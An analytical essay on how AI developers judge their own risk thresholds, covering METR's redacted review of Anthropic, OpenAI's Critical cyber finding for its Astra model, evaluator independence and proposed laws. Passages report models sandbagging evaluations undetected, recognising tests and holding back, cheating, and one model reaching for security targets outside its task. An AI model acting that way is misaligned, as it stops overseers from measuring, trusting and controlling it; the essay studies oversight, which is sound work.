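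The November terms were the best of the three, because readers could at least see where something was missing. The redactions covered most of what METR considered its best evidence, including forecasts for future models, an analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further, and its reasons for believing AI was the main cause of the acceleration.

Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, and other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown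 calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the limit to well-specified tasks.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend.

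### Had Anthropic already crossed it in October?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also worked out how much AI would have to help each researcher for overall progress to double:

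1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that gives labour and computing power equal weight, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the progress therefore takes 2² to 3², or four to nine times, as much labour.
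3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten but only weakly confirms it, because staff voted with emoji in a chat program and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

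Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is less secure. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. Suppose that the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. Then AI explains 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. The policy requires double the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, as well as double its fastest earlier pace, and

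2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

On METR's central figures, Anthropic would still have been short of the threshold in October. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace, as METR estimates, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to satisfy both comparisons. The 80% figure is very uncertain, and if AI explained the whole increase, a doubling would be enough. METR's reasons for the figure are redacted, so outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty.

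### The case for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended them but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. As Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he is one of the two people who decide how the company applies its policy.

The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do the same. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to withhold that information even if it were harmless, and readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered. METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and backed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence,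 which would let someone other than Anthropic's chosen evaluator examine it without giving it to competitors.

Anthropic has since released one set of internal figures, its record of pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, after OpenAI had done the same. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is a useful check on one source of progress, but it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

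### A determination in a share offering

Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in a document for investors, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10. At the estimated price of $70 to $78 a share, the public offering would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion for the company before fees.

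Zinner compared the filing with its two earlier versions and found that Anthropic had changed its account within about two weeks.

| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had determined that it met the threshold |

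Anthropic wrote that the determination reflected its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not its observations of current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or policy page.

One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card (the safety document that comes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the policy lets the company count an acceleration it expects. But someone who read only the card would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold.

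Readers cannot check the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic had redacted them from METR's report five days earlier. METR's published conclusions are also about July and October, so they do not confirm what Anthropic expects next.

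The Securities and Exchange Commission did not judge the claim either. The filing's cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has assessed its accuracy. Anthropic still has a legal reason to be candid, because investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in a prospectus. That liability may explain why the determination appeared there first, but it does not make the forecast more accurate.

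It is also unclear whether the determination triggers an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires one if a model is found to have crossed the threshold, but in November the company concluded that it had met the threshold without naming a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed that report under its agreement with Anthropic.

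The policy's planned response is mostly closer monitoring, including having AI search development records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. This fits a danger the company described to investors, that people might lose track of how its research works and find it hard to control.

On November 30, news reports described a pause in Anthropic's general releases. The policy does not list such a pause among the company's planned responses to this threshold. A pause also does little to reduce the threshold's main danger, which comes from the use of models inside the company. If internal work continues, outsiders may know even less about the models that are speeding it up.

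### OpenAI and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI took less than four weeks to make its determination on cyberattacks. On the night of August 6, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Broadly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal.

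Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on further tests.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the doubt with a positive finding. The company gave three main kinds of evidence:

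- Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers to that test in training, so it built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

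The second test is better evidence than the first, because newer flaws are less likely to have been in the training data. The expert assessments are closest to what the threshold describes, but one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not specify how much the experts guided the model. The published evidence therefore falls somewhat short of the threshold as worded. This shortfall matters less than it would if OpenAI had found the model safe, because a mistake would have made OpenAI too cautious.

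The decision that Astra was safe enough to release is harder to check, because OpenAI had to choose the standard for adequate safeguards and decide whether it had met that standard within the same few weeks. OpenAI reported that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

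OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse its abilities without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after a known incident, so it is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

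The delay had consequences. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It released Astra on September 3 but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, though OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests. This result weakens any later finding that a model is below a threshold, because a low score could mean that the model is weak or that it is hiding what it can do. It does not undermine the Critical finding, since a model cannot fake an attack that works.

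### Grading its own safety goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also sets goals for the company's safeguards, and Anthropic reports when it has met them. One goal concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Zinner, Anthropic wanted its internal testing to find more ways round its safeguards than all the participants combined in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026.

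Comparing Anthropic's internal tests with its bounty programmes is useful because outside hackers are a demanding standard. But Anthropic runs both and also judged the result. It can influence how much time, money and access each side gets, and it decides which discoveries count. To assess the comparison, a reader would need to know how many serious weaknesses each side found over the same period, against the same version of the safeguards.

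It would help even more to know how many weaknesses both sides found. Suppose that the internal team finds 40 and the outsiders find 20. If the two sides search independently, a standard estimate of the total number of weaknesses is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

| Found by both sides | Estimated total | Found by at least one side | Probably still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
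| 18 | 40 × 20 / 18 ≈ 44 | 42 | 2 |
| 10 | 40 × 20 / 10 = 80 | 50 | 30 |

The internal team beats the outsiders by two to one in both cases, so Anthropic could mark the goal complete in either. In the second case, about 30 undiscovered weaknesses would remain for attackers to find.

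## What the record of milestones says about trusting thresholds

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, run the tests and decide the results, much as they did with many of their grand challenges. DeepMind said it had mastered Go before its program had played a top player, and OpenAI graded its own automated research intern. This record gives some reason to distrust a company's report that a model is below a threshold. But companies have different reasons to mislead about thresholds than about grand challenges, and a threshold decision is much harder to support with evidence.

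### What carries over

For most thresholds, one company writes the criterion, chooses the tests, holds the evidence and announces the result. Outsiders had more control over the best milestones. The Fredkin Prize set the criterion for chess before any machine could meet it, and CASP's assessors scored the protein predictions. By this measure, rulings on thresholds deserve less trust than those milestones.

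Companies have also rewritten criteria as their systems approached them. DeepMind accepted a lower level of play in StarCraft II than it had already reported, though under harder conditions. Anthropic last revised its automated-research threshold four months before declaring it met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. It found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

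The record is more reassuring about the results themselves. Few people doubt Deep Blue's match score, AlphaStar's rank or AlphaFold's marks at CASP. Critics mostly objected to the choice of criterion, the test conditions or the wording of the claim. If threshold rulings follow the same pattern, readers can usually believe the test scores in a risk report, but should closely examine where the company set the threshold and how it described a close result. METR's dispute with Anthropic over "not yet by a factor of 2" was of this kind.

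### A reward for "yes" and a reward for "no"

A company has an incentive to claim that it has reached a milestone and to deny that its model has reached a threshold that would require costly safeguards, so the two kinds of claim are likely to err in opposite directions. Even if OpenAI exaggerated its progress towards general intelligence, that is not a reason to assume it also exaggerates how dangerous its models are.

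A simple calculation shows how a company could lean towards "no" without lying. Suppose that safeguards cost *C*, that a model over the threshold would do harm *H* without them, and that the company would bear a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. If *q* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, safeguards save the company money when

*q* > *C* / (*sH*),

but they are worth their cost to society as a whole when *q* > *C* / *H*. With safeguards at $100 million, harm of $10 billion and a company share of one tenth, society should want action once the probability passes 1%. The company has a financial reason to act only above 10%. People who work there may care about the harm for its own sake, but the company can still drift towards "no" simply by asking for more evidence before it acts.

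GovAI reports that Anthropic made a similar point about its own former policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare a crossing. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, that reason weakened, but a declaration also became less useful because it now triggers less action. Any framework that lets the developer decide whether it has crossed a threshold faces this trade-off between encouraging candid declarations and attaching strict consequences to them.

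Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met less than nine months after dropping the commitment. The timing fits the view that milder consequences encourage honesty, but nobody can know what the company would have declared under the old policy.

### When a danger is also an advertisement

A company can profit from calling its model dangerous, because a program that can break into well-protected systems is plainly powerful. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Dario Amodei's June policy proposals would bring fresh accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios "as a marketing ploy" or seeking strict rules to protect its lead. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for slower development while his company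 was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

The share offering makes Anthropic liable to investors, which gives it a reason to disclose a threshold it believes it has met. It has a weaker reason to disclose a forecast, because forecasts are hard to prove false. But many investors would welcome the news that AI is doubling the pace of Anthropic's research, so the November determination was not clearly against the company's interest.

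Caution may also improve a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its value in hiring.

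Anthropic has also accepted delays. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research that would improve later ones.

Companies earn these rewards for caution that people can see. If a company quietly decides that an internal model is below a threshold, it avoids the expense of safeguards, and outsiders may never learn that the decision was close. These decisions therefore need more outside checking than public warnings do.

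### Rewriting a threshold

Anthropic argues that nobody can write good criteria for AI years in advance, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains some evidence for this. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also found that a three-month testing schedule led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In the July 2026 entry, Anthropic admits that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

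Outsiders have had the same difficulty. The Fredkin Prize's rules did not provide for two rival world champions, and programs proved able to exceed CASP's informal threshold for experimental accuracy.

In his commentary on the August risk report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects a company to act if its model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Even so, he wants companies to honour thresholds when they think a crossing "should not count". This is a good reply to Anthropic, because a threshold that binds a company only when the company agrees with it adds little to the company's own judgement.

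A company could revise its thresholds as it learned more and still be bound by them if it applied each revision only to models it had not yet begun to train. It would keep most of its flexibility but could not loosen a threshold to suit a model already in training or testing. Anthropic's change log does not prevent such revisions, but it does let outsiders see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues say that without such records they cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise.

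### Why absence is harder to show

One success proves that a system can do something at least sometimes, but failures don't prove that it can't, because the next attempt might succeed. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match, but its win in the first game showed that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions.

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and that testers see it fail *n* times out of *n*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that the testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

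(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After thirty failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 10%. An attacker who can keep trying would almost certainly succeed eventually even at a much lower rate. At a success rate of 9.5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is over 99%. Testers can lower this upper limit with more attempts, but this gets expensive when each one takes days of work or needs an expert to judge the result.

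The calculation covers only the model as the testers used it. Other users might draw out more of its ability with better instructions, tools or extra training, which is called elicitation. If skilled users would succeed three times as often as the testers, a limit of about 10% becomes about 30%. More attempts of the same kind would not reveal the difference, and the testers do not know how large it is.

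Developers pursuing milestones had a strong incentive to get the best from their systems. IBM, for example, employed a grandmaster for months to improve Deep Blue. A company has less incentive to try as hard when it is testing for an ability that would cost it money if found. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave one measure of effort, 1% of computing power for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. The new standard is closer to the danger but much harder for an outsider to check.

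Weak searches for flaws misled people about Go programs too. Anyone who took years of ordinary play as evidence that KataGo was robust would have been wrong.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, a problem with no parallel in the older milestones. If it does so in one run, it will probably do so in all thirty, so the runs are not independent and testers may learn little more from them than from one. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. OpenAI has found that Astra can deliberately do badly without being detected when told to.

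Evaluators have begun to check for this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reading the reasoning works only if it reveals what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on the company's honesty. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models became more capable.

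### What companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
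|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. If so, governance is the weakest part of many frameworks but also one of the easiest to improve. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause.

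The scores measure what companies' documents say rather than how the companies behave, and the researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which removed the pause commitment and added regular risk reports. A low score shows that outsiders have few commitments to hold a company to, but it doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous.

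### Criteria, scoring and hostile tests

The best-run milestones suggest remedies for these weaknesses. One is to fix the criterion beforehand, as Anthropic did for the red-teaming goal it marked complete in October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set the goal on February 19, 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and promised to report whether its own discoveries were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of its bounty hunters. People would have noticed if the company had switched to an easier comparison, although "more substantial" left it some room for interpretation. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify the tests for its capability thresholds in this much detail.

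Blind outside scoring of thresholds hardly exists. The nearest thing is probably a pilot in which one outside assessor, METR, examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, though METR knew whose systems it was examining. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it found no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report.

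CASP could score predictions blind because biologists agreed on how to measure them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Measurement is also a problem, and it is hardest for loss of control, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cyberattack capability is easier to measure, since a working attack is a clear result.

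Blind tests could also measure how good the testers are. An outside body could train some models to hide a known skill, mix them with a new model, and ask testers to assess them all without knowing which was which. If the testers missed half the hidden skills, their failure to find a skill in the new model would be weak evidence that the model lacked it.

Hostile testers already have some access. Anthropic's bounty programme pays people to defeat its biological-weapons safeguards, much as OpenAI invited players to beat its Dota 2 program. But a bounty on safeguards does not test whether an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. Finding KataGo's flaw took repeated access to a copy of the program. Companies will not give the public that kind of access to a dangerous model, so they would have to give it to a smaller group that they cannot easily control.

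### Published failures

Developers of game-playing AI could keep quiet about tests that went badly. Anthropic's policy now requires its risk reports to cover missed safety goals and lapses in its safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not covered contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web, it also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. It is encouraging that a company published evidence against itself, but outsiders still cannot tell how many failures it missed or left out.

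The policy partly protects against omissions. Anthropic must share the full risk report with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously, and it may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### Who picks the reviewers

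Under the same policy, Anthropic chooses its external reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Neither they nor their superiors may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic also excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself.

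The reviewers see a version of the risk report redacted only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report, the redactions and the company's conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These rules make it hard for Anthropic to silence a reviewer, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers.

METR has done most of this work so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk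 analysis.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is too close to the industry to count as independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's rules on personal relationships would not exclude a reviewer because of a friendship.

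Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic invited it and can end the arrangement. The objection that METR lacks independence is less convincing, since METR publicly criticised what both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports said about automated research. But a company that can choose its evaluator might pick a more lenient one next time.

OpenAI took a similar step on November 16, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

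### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

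The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. In a joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

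OpenAI has not said in detail what the researchers did, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company needs rules about confidential material, especially if it lets evaluators in. But employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say too little, even if the company never meant to discourage them. Written rules on what staff may share, with an outside body to hear disputes, would protect both sides.

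### What the law requires

The laws now in place mostly make companies publish their promises. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards on their models' abilities and risks. New York's law is the RAISE Act. California's law, SB 53, also covers models that companies use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

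SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company write them, and vague promises are harder to break. The maximum fine is also small for a company that hopes to raise at least $56 billion from its share offering. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Outsiders therefore set part of the standard, but companies still make the first judgment about their own models.

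### Amodei's proposals

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. Stanton lists five principles he proposed for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
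- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined legal process.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next.
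- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The second proposal would do the most to change who rules on thresholds, because an agency that does not pay for safeguards has no financial reason to rule that a threshold hasn't been crossed. It might have political reasons, which is presumably why Amodei wants a defined process. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. In the earlier calculation, liability raises the share of the harm that a company bears, so the company would have reason to act at a lower probability of danger.

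A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress was more limited. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the October news report that revealed it. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas.

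None of these proposals is law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passed.

The October draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. But a company that chooses its evaluator can still reward a lenient one by hiring it again. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and charging the companies for the work.
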